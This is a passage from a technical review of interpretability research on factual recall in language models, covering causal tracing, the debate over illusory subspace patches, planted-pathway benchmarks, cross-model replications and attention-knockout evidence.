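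To test factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a single direction in an MLP's activations so that patching from "The Colosseum is in" made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They found directions that changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Someone who saw only the successful patch might have concluded that this MLP carries the location of the Eiffel Tower.

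They expect similar directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, whatever those MLPs do. In GPT-2 small, they found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out, and the patch separates them. They thought this was less likely, partly because such cancellation would have to happen in a great many layers, but conceded that they had no definition of the true explanation to test it against.

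Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry will be common but consider it an ordinary fact about how networks represent information, not an illusion. They also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, they took the direction of the third value, which carries the signal, and removed its disconnected part. The patch then moved the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

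That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of unit length, and at unit length the shortened direction moves the output to 5. Rescaling therefore leaves no loss, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. But the illusory direction also moves the output to 5 when rescaled, and without rescaling it keeps two-fifths of its effect, more than the genuine direction keeps. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Makelov and colleagues also call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of the directions.

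Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of predictions on the real models as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes no prediction. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit-difference measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three contributions of this size would flip the answer.

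Wu and colleagues' objection to the factual-recall case is harder to answer. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on that same pair, so it may only produce one particular answer. The case is therefore weak evidence against DAS when researchers train it on many examples and test it on others, but it is still a reason for caution when they fit a direction to a single fact.

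The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, they flipped about 70% of predictions through the hidden state after layer 8 and about 4% through the MLP. The groups disagree about whether a route that works only under patching counts as a discovery about the network. It does if the claim is that the network contains a direction that can control its output. For a claim about what the MLP does on ordinary prompts, the negligible effect of patching the whole MLP is better evidence.

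### Planting hidden pathways

Neither group could test its view on a language model where it already knew which successes were genuine. In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen obtained that knowledge by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their two tasks don't involve facts. One is subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys near the cabinet", and the other is choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

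Each pathway consists of 24 units that read the input to a later MLP at the last token. A unit fires only if its reading exceeds, by a margin, the highest value Liu and Chen observed on any of their prompts. The pathways are therefore inactive in every ordinary run and don't change the model's decisions. After an intervention succeeds, Liu and Chen switch the pathways off. If the answer flips back, the intervention worked through the pathways rather than through the mechanism the model ordinarily uses.

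Of the four types of pathway, one writes directly to the output, one drives a single existing neuron, and one spreads its effect over 64 neurons. These three cause activity that single neurons never show in ordinary runs. The fourth spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual, as with the point (1, 1) in the circle example.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which differ in model, task, layer, pathway and random seed. They then tested how well each of several measurements separated wrong-route successes from genuine ones, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

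Liu and Chen's test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, checks the later layers rather than measuring the distance between the patched state and natural states. They record the range of values that each later MLP neuron takes at the last token in ordinary runs with the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while keeping each of these neurons within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. A variant first moves each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to similar natural activations, which can also remove unusual combinations of activations.

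| Measurement | AUROC, neurons outside their range | AUROC, neurons within their range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Keeping each later neuron in its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving activations onto the natural surface | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Neither distance to the nearest natural state nor distance from the local surface of natural states ever scored above 0.62. On the pronoun task both scored below 0.5 in every model, so the wrong-route successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the state can switch the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, did better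 in GPT-2 but worse than guessing in Qwen on all the pathways that single neurons reveal. A normal-looking patched state is therefore weak evidence that a success is genuine.

The downstream test did well when single neurons left their normal range. Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check, because the test is designed to detect such pathways. When every neuron stayed within its range, the basic test scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The variant raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but it was close to chance on pronouns in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57). Anyone using either version still needs other evidence to rule out unusual combinations of individually normal activations.

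The benchmark also supports Makelov and colleagues' warning about optimized searches. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that single neurons could reveal. On average, 81% to 100% of its successes got most of their effect from those pathways. The share was at most 7% on the agreement task in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong. A training penalty on unusual activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty worked much less well when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

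### Suspect successes in unmodified models

Planted pathways can't show how often real ones occur, so Liu and Chen also applied their test to the original models, adding the indirect-object task for all but the smaller Pythia. They counted a success as suspect if keeping neurons in range removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. In every model and task, 0.0% of successes were suspect for whole-state patches, and at most 0.8% were suspect for mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS.

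The exception was a restricted version of DAS in Qwen, which could not use the direction that ordinary DAS had found or the most prominent directions in which the states vary. About 30% of its successes on agreement were suspect, both with one prominent direction excluded (49 of 154) and with four excluded (47 of 155). The same search in Pythia-6.9B, with one direction excluded, produced 2,232 successes, and none was suspect. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates, because later layers may respond to the clamping itself and make the dependence look larger than it is.

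In a sensitivity check on the models with planted pathways, this count caught 80% to 94% of the successes that used the wrong route when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when none did. The low figures for unmodified models therefore rule out only hidden pathways that push single neurons out of their range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention or another position.

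The scores for individual configurations are less stable than the averages. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-route successes fell from 246 to 66, and the downstream test's AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Restoring whole states in a causal trace

Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state after layer 15 that GPT-2 XL had reached on the clean prompt. Copying the whole vector cannot combine a disconnected part of one state with a dormant part of another, so Makelov and colleagues' illusion does not arise at that cell. Liu and Chen's 0.0% for whole-state patches is also encouraging, although their tasks do not involve recalling facts.

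Restoring one clean state leaves the rest of the run corrupted. In the Space Needle trace, attention at later positions combines a clean state at "le" with noisy ones at "The", "Space" and "Need", which no ordinary prompt produces. Liu and Chen patched between two intact prompts that differed in one variable, so their result does not cover traces that add noise. A trace that replaces tokens instead is closer to what they tested.

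Restoring MLP outputs carries a greater risk of creating an unnatural state. The hidden state at "le" then adds clean MLP outputs to the embedding and attention outputs from the corrupted run, so it mixes two runs just as (1, 1) mixes two natural points. The severing test also creates mixed states, by adding corrupted MLP outputs to a clean state. Meng and colleagues' evidence that MLPs matter more than attention comes from these two experiments, so it is more vulnerable to hidden pathways than their evidence about the position of the early site. No one has shown that such pathways produced either result.

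An experimenter could adapt Liu and Chen's test to check whether the restoration depends on unusual activity. For the Space Needle, the experimenter would collect many intact prompts that the model completes with "Seattle" and record the range of each later MLP neuron. They would then repeat the restoration while keeping those neurons within their recorded ranges at both the last subject token and the end of the prompt. The subject token is included because the early site seems to work through MLPs there. A sharp fall in the recovery would suggest that the restoration does depend on unusual activity. The corrupted run needs the same limits for comparison, because the noise alone may push neurons out of range. Finding enough prompts with the same answer will be difficult for many facts, though it was easy in Liu and Chen's two main tasks because each had only two possible answers.

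## Repeating the trace across prompts, facts and models

Meng and colleagues' map of GPT-2 XL averages results from 1,000 prompts, and very different patterns for individual facts can produce the same average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring any one of ten middle layers recovers 8 points of probability for every fact. The average map then shows 8 points in each of those layers. Now suppose instead that each fact depends on only one of the ten layers, where restoration recovers 80 points, and that a tenth of the facts depend on each layer. The average map is the same. It shows that the middle layers matter for these facts as a group, but only traces of individual facts can show whether any of them has a definite location.

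### Facts that break the pattern

Meng and colleagues include some of these individual traces in their appendix. When GPT-2 XL predicts Microsoft as the developer of NTFS, a file system, the decisive MLPs are at the last letter of "NTFS", which matches the average. In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and the information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". The model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters depends on "Mitsubishi" and not on "Electric", and its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depends mainly on "Madame". In one of the atypical traces, restoring a clean state at the last subject token made the right answer less likely.

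In all three names, an early word narrows down the answer. "Windows" is enough to suggest Microsoft, and the state at that token would be the same for any other product whose name starts with "Windows". These traces may therefore accurately describe how the model answers, even though they don't match the average.

Other traces have no clear early site. In one, the model predicts with low confidence that a person plays the piano. No window of MLPs at the tokens of the person's name is decisive, and the prediction seems to depend mostly on the word "performing" in the prompt.

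Meng and colleagues call their exceptions representative, but they don't report how many of the 1,000 facts are exceptions. In GPT-NeoX, restoring a hidden state before the last subject token lowers the right answer's probability on average, which suggests that facts like Windows Media Player are a minority there. A direct count would be more useful, so anyone publishing an average map could also report the share of facts whose strongest effect is at the last subject token, and how the strongest layers are distributed. Hase and colleagues found that the strongest layer varied widely across 652 facts in GPT-J.

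### The same fact in other words

If a trace finds where a model stores a fact, rewording the prompt should not change the result much. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present a graphical tool for tracing and editing models and use it to trace two facts in GPT-2 XL, each with three wordings.

| Prompt | Layer identified |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
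| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

The results for the Eiffel Tower differ by up to eight layers, a sixth of the model's depth. The prompts that gave layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower" and differ only after the name, so their clean hidden states are identical throughout the name. If the MLPs at "Tower" add information about Paris, they do so in the same layers for both prompts. The four-layer difference must therefore come from how later tokens use those states, or from the corruption. The layer with the strongest effect depends partly on the rest of the sentence, so it doesn't simply show where the model stores the fact.

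Six prompts about two facts are a very small sample. Benz and colleagues mention similar variation for other facts but give no counts, and they say the results tended to converge on a similar region of the model. In a separate example, the trace for Elon Musk's birthplace pointed to layer 7. They conclude that causal tracing may not be suitable for locating a fact in a single layer and that the variation needs more investigation.

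They also report only the top layer for each prompt, not how far ahead of the others it was. If restoring layer 16 recovers 30 points and restoring layer 12 recovers 29, a new sample of noise could reverse the order. An experimenter could check this by tracing the same prompt several times with fresh noise, then comparing the variation between runs with the variation between wordings. The rewordings in CounterFact make it possible to run this test on a large scale.

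Related work on prompt wording studies "knowledge neurons", the individual neurons that score highest when researchers attribute a factual answer to parts of the model. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that some facts have no fixed set of these neurons and proposes that the relevant neurons depend on the query. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) warns that using one prompt per fact may give inaccurate locations, because a model's performance varies greatly between prompts, and argues for using several queries in several languages.

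These findings make it more plausible that wording matters, but they don't show that different wordings move the peak of a causal trace. Each MLP in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so two wordings could rely on different neurons in the same MLP without changing which layer has the strongest effect.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A prompt can also make the right answer likely with little help from the subject. Benz and colleagues converted GPT-2 XL's intermediate states into token scores, using the matrix that normally produces the final prediction. "Seattle" was among the ten highest-scoring tokens by layer 3 for one of the two Space Needle prompts that end in "downtown", and by layer 2 for the other. They think the model was matching "downtown" with "Seattle", since the effect disappeared for the prompt that ends in "of". In Arora's trace, "Seattle" remained the third most likely token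 after noise had damaged the landmark's whole name.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built datasets that separate four situations: exact recall of a fact, answers based on heuristics, guesswork, and generic language modelling. A model using a heuristic might, for example, answer that a person with an Italian-sounding name was born in Italy. They built a separate dataset for each model, since one model may recall a fact that another can only guess.

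They then ran causal traces on each type of prompt. For exact recall, the MLPs in the middle layers were important, as Meng and colleagues had found. For heuristics and guesswork, late MLPs at the last token of the prompt were critical instead. An average over a mixed set of prompts would combine these patterns and would depend on how many guesses the set contained.

The result for exact recall supports Meng and colleagues, because the middle-layer effect remains when guesses are excluded. But Saynova and colleagues found the same pattern for generic language modelling, so a peak in the middle MLPs is expected from recall but does not establish that the model is recalling a fact. This fits a possibility the severing test left open, that these MLPs partly assemble the meaning of a name or phrase.

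Meng and colleagues used a loose standard for deciding that a model knew a fact, so they probably counted some guesses as knowledge. Low-confidence guesses would have had little influence on the average map, which depends most on confident answers, but confident answers based on shortcuts could have had more.

The model may be using a shortcut when it answers the prompt about Madame de Montesson. A French title is a good clue to a French place of death, so the model could answer correctly without having stored any facts about her. An experimenter could test this by substituting the names of other women with the same title who died elsewhere. If the answer stayed the same, the trace would have located the shortcut rather than a fact about her. A quicker way to screen a large dataset is to replace each subject with a generic phrase, such as "the building", and drop the prompts for which the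 right answer remains likely.

### GPT, Llama and Qwen

The largest comparison across model families is by Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They traced 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact facts that each model had completed correctly. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model (distillation). Each followed the pattern of the model it came from, so the study provides no evidence about DeepSeek's own architecture.

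In the main GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token had a large effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, early attention layers had a notably large effect, most of it in the fourth of the 28 layers. ("Early" here overlaps with what Meng and colleagues call the middle. For GPT-2 XL, Choe and colleagues concentrated on layers 0 to 15, just below the MLP peak that Meng and colleagues found at layer 17.)

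Choe and colleagues then applied the severing test to the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the restored state's effect disappeared.

| Model | Effect lost, attention severed | Effect lost, MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

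By this test, the two Qwen-based models depend on MLPs about as much as Llama does, and attention matters most in GPT-2 XL, which conflicts with the restoration results. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked, whereas MLPs handle each token separately and offer no other route.

The design of the severing test may also explain the conflict. In the Space Needle prompt, attention at a restored "le" still reads the corrupted states of the earlier subject tokens, so freezing its output at the corrupted value removes little useful information. Restoring a clean attention output, by contrast, brings back what attention gathered from the uncorrupted name. The severing test could therefore miss an attention layer that combines the parts of a name.

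If attention only assembled the subject's name from its tokens, its effect should mostly disappear for one-token subjects. Choe and colleagues tested 100 prompts with such subjects, and the Qwen-based models still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models. Attention at a one-token subject can still use information from that token, so it may be transforming the name as well as assembling it. In every model they tested on these prompts, the token right after the subject also became more important.

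To settle the conflict, Choe and colleagues knocked out the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token by setting them to zero across five adjacent layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most probable tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early MLPs substantially lowered this count in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, and knocking out early attention did so in Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distilled version. They concluded that Qwen relies more on early attention than on MLPs to recall facts.

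The knockout is reasonable evidence that Qwen needs early attention at the subject, but weaker evidence that attention retrieves the fact. The score counts words associated with the subject, whether or not they answer a particular question, and a model that couldn't combine the parts of the name would lose those words too. Setting outputs to zero also does extra damage, as Li and Janson showed when they compared it with optimal ablation in GPT-2 small.

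The results don't consistently follow model family, either. GPT-2 Large showed strong early attention effects when Choe and colleagues restored its modules, and the knockout suggested that early attention also mattered in Llama-3.2-3B. The 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen needed both modules, while the 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that early MLPs were the main site and early attention a secondary one. In their own appendix, Choe and colleagues describe both modules as contributing across the Qwen family. The evidence therefore supports the claim that early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, but not that it has replaced the MLPs.

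Nobody has explained the difference. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP widths, attention head counts, attention types and vocabularies, but none of these consistently predicted which module would dominate. For example, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B use the same type of attention and have MLPs of similar width, yet their restoration results differ.

### Masked diffusion, speech and mixtures of experts

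In a GPT-style model, the last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name, which could be the only reason the early site appears there. Masked diffusion models can help test this because they fill in masked tokens using the words on both sides, so every token has access to the full name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with GPT-style models of similar size. The table gives the largest share of the lost probability that restoration at the last subject token recovered, for the facts on which each model was least and most confident.

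| Model | Type | Least confident third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | GPT-style | 72.6% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 17.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-style | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 33.6% | 52.6% |

In all four models, the peak stayed in the early to middle layers whether confidence was low or high. It was much weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts with similar clean probabilities. On those facts, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's. Dream's shared location is only modest evidence, because its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so it can't have inherited its early site from a GPT-style model. In six further models, three of them diffusion models, the strongest effect was at the last subject token in all but DiffuGPT-m, where it was at the first.

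The trace also depends on whether the input is written or spoken. Modica and colleagues traced SpiritLM, a model built on the text model Llama 2 that accepts both text and speech. Across 754 prompts, its traces for written input were nearly identical to Llama 2's. With spoken input, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, although some remained around the subject.

The recordings may partly explain this. Modica and colleagues generated them with a speech synthesizer, and a small transcription model got 19% of the words wrong, though proper names are hard to transcribe. They also had to estimate which stretch of sound corresponded to the subject. They say they can't tell whether the weaker effects come from problems like these or from the model itself.

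Lu and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models and restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the combined output of the experts in layer 44, near the end of the model's 48 layers, raised the logit difference by 0.901. One of the 128 experts accounted for 51.4% of that gain. Inserting that expert's output from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.032), which suggests the output carried information specific to the fact.

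In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected did 0.175 worse than the other active experts. But the pair of experts that the model used for each prompt outperformed other pairs by 0.303 on average. Successfully restoring a layer may therefore depend on one expert in one model and on a combination in another. Since Saynova and colleagues linked late MLPs at the last token with heuristics and guesswork, it would be worth sorting Lu and colleagues' prompts in the same way.

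### How far the location carries over

The effect at the last subject token is the most stable part of Meng and colleagues' result. It appears in GPT, Llama and Qwen models and in most of the masked diffusion models, though not for every fact. The layers involved are also fairly consistently early to middle, but their exact position varies a lot, from a little over a third of the way through GPT-2 XL to about a seventh of the way through Qwen2.5-1.5B. The type of module varies too, and early attention matters much more in some models than in others.

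The replications are less independent than they might seem from the number of models. Choe and colleagues, Modica and colleagues, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* all used facts that Meng and colleagues collected, and all corrupted the subject with noise. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle MLPs was hardly visible when they replaced the subject's tokens instead of adding noise. The same could be true of the newer models. Tracing them with token replacement would test this, and we would learn more from that than from tracing another model with noise.

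## Following a location to a mechanism

Suppose a trace of the Space Needle prompt has passed every check so far, and the middle layers at "le" matter under several corruptions and wordings. To explain the mechanism, we would still need to know what information the state at "le" contains, when that information reaches the last token, and which module turns it into "Seattle". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) investigated all three questions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

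### Blocking the path to the last token

Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked it selectively, using a method called attention knockout. The experimenter runs the model on the intact prompt and chooses a source token, such as "le", and a range of layers. Each attention head in those layers computes a raw score for every source token and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Before the conversion, the experimenter sets the last token's score for "le" to minus infinity, which makes that weight zero and increases the weights on the other tokens. The experimenter then measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

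Unlike a causal trace, knockout starts from a clean run and removes a connection to test whether the prediction depends on it. Knockout also shows when information moves rather than which states contain it.

Geva and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking all the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. The other tokens before the last one express the relation, and blocking them lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later.

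The size of these effects is less certain than their order. Blocking attention to the first token of a prompt substantially harms the prediction whatever that token is, and in many prompts it belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop for the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation's tokens in layers 5 to 20 had caused a drop of about 20%, but the drop was less than 5% with the first token unblocked. The effects for the subject and the relation still peaked in different layers.

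Geva and colleagues also blocked every subject token except one in GPT-2 XL. The prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when the last subject token was among those blocked, but the prediction usually stayed the same when that token was the one left unblocked. This method adds no noise, and its results support Meng and colleagues' choice of the last subject token.

Geva and colleagues warn that information can get past a knockout by reaching the last token in layers below the blocked ones. They reduce this problem by blocking several adjacent layers, since blocking the relation's tokens in only one layer of GPT-2 XL had no significant effect. Even with a wider block, information can still move from "le" to "downtown" and from there to the last token. So a small drop doesn't show that the subject's information went unused, though a large drop is good evidence that the model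 relies on the direct connection.

### What the subject's state contains

Geva and colleagues used the model's output matrix to convert the state at the last subject token into token scores, then looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Their measure, the attributes rate, is the share of the 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, scored 4.1%.

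Despite its name, the measure counts words associated with the subject, whether or not they are true of it. The set of qualifying tokens is also large, at about 1,150 per subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the model's list included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

This way of reading a state is also less accurate in early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the rise may come from better decoding rather than new information. They doubt this explains the whole trend, because the rate kept rising in the last few layers, where the method is more accurate.

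They tested which modules build the state by setting module outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten early layers. Zeroing the MLP outputs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while zeroing the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. The early MLPs are therefore necessary for a high attributes rate, although that rate still depends on decoding the state. Like the severing test, this result doesn't show whether these MLPs supply the facts or only assemble the subject's name.

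### Extracting one attribute

Geva and colleagues next decoded what each attention layer adds to the state at the last token. They counted an extraction event when the highest-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of prompts had at least one extraction event in an attention layer, and 31.3% had one in an MLP. About a third of the prompts had no extraction by attention, so the account does not cover every correct answer.

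Attention performed an extraction on 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject tokens reduced this to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the non-subject tokens reduced it to 31.5%. In another test, Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an early version of the subject's states instead of the current one. This cut extraction by up to half, which is direct evidence that attention depends on the processing at the subject's tokens.

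At an extraction event, the answer ranked first in the attention output but only about 1,000th on average when the subject's state was decoded. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention selects the attribute rather than just copying the state's top-ranked token. The low rank could also mean that the state holds the answer in a form that the attention head can use but the output matrix cannot decode.

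Some of the link between subject and answer may even be in the attention weights. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights connected one of the subject's tokens to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". This would count against a claim that facts are stored only in MLPs. However, they read the weights using raw token embeddings, while the head receives a state that many layers have changed. Some heads that often extract answers also link "Sven" with "Swedish", which would help a model guess someone's nationality from a name.

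Together these experiments give a three-step account of recall, with different kinds of support for each step.

| Step | Evidence from intervention | Evidence from decoding or interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Early MLPs enrich the subject's state | Zeroing them lowers the attributes rate by about 88% | The attributes rate itself |
| The relation reaches the last token | Blocking the relation's tokens lowers the answer's probability | Reading the last token's state as a "query" about the subject |
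| Attention extracts the attribute | Blocking the subject's tokens lowers the answer's probability and the extraction rate | The answer is the top token in an attention output for 68.2% of prompts |

Choe and colleagues' knockout experiments, which used a version of the attributes rate, suggest that attention may take over some of the enrichment in Qwen. The relation's role has less support, because knockout shows that the model depends on the relation's tokens, but not what it uses them for.

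### Contributions that each fall short

In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation determines which attribute attention extracts from the subject. But a model could also answer correctly if the subject and the relation each independently raised the scores of several tokens, and the right answer was the only token whose score they both raised. Here is an example with invented logits for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of".

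| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("Colosseum") | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation ("country") | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only possible tokens, either source alone would give "Italy" a probability of 47%, tied with a wrong answer, and both together would give it 79%.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that models mainly recall facts in this additive way. They studied 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mostly in Pythia-2.8B. For each attention head, they calculated how much its output adds directly to the logit of the right answer, then split that amount by whether it comes from the subject's tokens or the relation's. They call a head a subject head if the subject's share is more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. MLPs at the last token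 also contribute.

Across the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the logit. Relation heads and MLPs raised the logits of many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one.

The subject heads' behaviour is hardest to reconcile with the idea of a query. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that attended more to the subject when the relation required it, and all of them dealt with countries. In Pythia-2.8B, then, the relation seems to contribute mostly by raising its own set of answers.

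Their calculation of logit shares is a form of decoding, so they also ran an intervention. They removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and left everything else unchanged, because self-repair could have hidden the effect of an ordinary removal. The loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability, rose for all four groups on every relation they report, but by very different amounts. Removing relation heads raised it by 710% on one set of country prompts and by only 11% on prompts about nutrients, and removing subject heads raised it by 17% on sports. It is also unsurprising that the loss rose, since the logits are close to a sum and removing a term that supports the right answer is bound to lower that answer's logit.

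In a second, more informative intervention, Chughtai and colleagues copied the outputs of the five most important relation heads between prompts with the same relation but different subjects. For sports, this did not lower performance on average, which supports their claim that these heads don't depend on the athlete. For countries, the logit difference fell slightly.

The division of labour was less clear in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One head raised the correct sport for each athlete while attending only to the relation's tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from those tokens to the subject, the head instead raised the same sports for every athlete. Earlier attention had evidently copied information about the athlete to the word "sport". A knockout at the last token does not block this kind of indirect route. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated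 circuits.

If recall is additive, a causal trace that adds noise only to the subject will miss the relation's contribution. This would explain why the noised Space Needle prompt still produced city names, and why "Seattle" scored highly so early in Benz and colleagues' prompts ending in "downtown".

### Early MLPs as a lookup

Neither account explains how the early MLPs get from a name to an attribute. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out neuron by neuron. They studied the narrow task of recalling which sport an athlete plays, and reduced the part of a pretrained language model that performs the lookup to five MLP layers. These layers take the summed embeddings of the name's tokens and produce a state in which particular directions represent the sport. This reduced model was 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes.

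This is stronger evidence about the MLPs than the severing test or the attributes rate. The extracted layers received only the tokens of the name and produced the sport, so they must have done more than assemble the name for later modules to use. But the evidence covers only one relation, and even if an MLP can supply a fact by itself, the full model may also get that fact from other sources.

Nanda and colleagues could not find an interpretable algorithm inside the five layers. They ruled out some simple hypotheses but, by their own account, mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal. There may be no simple algorithm to find. Nothing about the words "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball, so the shortest description of what the layers do may be a list of athletes and their sports. In that case, "the early MLPs look up the attribute" would correctly summarize their input and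 output but would not explain how the neurons perform the lookup.

### Do the MLPs hold knowledge?

Meng's thesis, *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, describes factual recall as a sparse, localizable computation in the MLP weights. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) accept that MLPs store complex patterns but deny that those patterns are knowledge.

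Niu and colleagues first argue that the same methods locate grammar just as easily. They took a gradient-based search that Dai and colleagues had used to trace facts to between two and five MLP neurons, and applied it to the agreement between words such as "these" and the nouns that follow. In BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words, the search found one neuron for singular words and another for plural words, in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" and "both" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but can also describe a singular one. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron responds to which words tend to occur together rather than to a rule of grammar. They also ran causal traces on grammatical prompts and found no clear distinction between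 an early and a late site.

Niu and colleagues base their second argument on edits to the model's weights. After they edited GPT-2 XL to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, meant to make it say that a lawyer treats a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Someone who knew these facts would recognize them in either wording. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs hold "token expression patterns", which link particular words.

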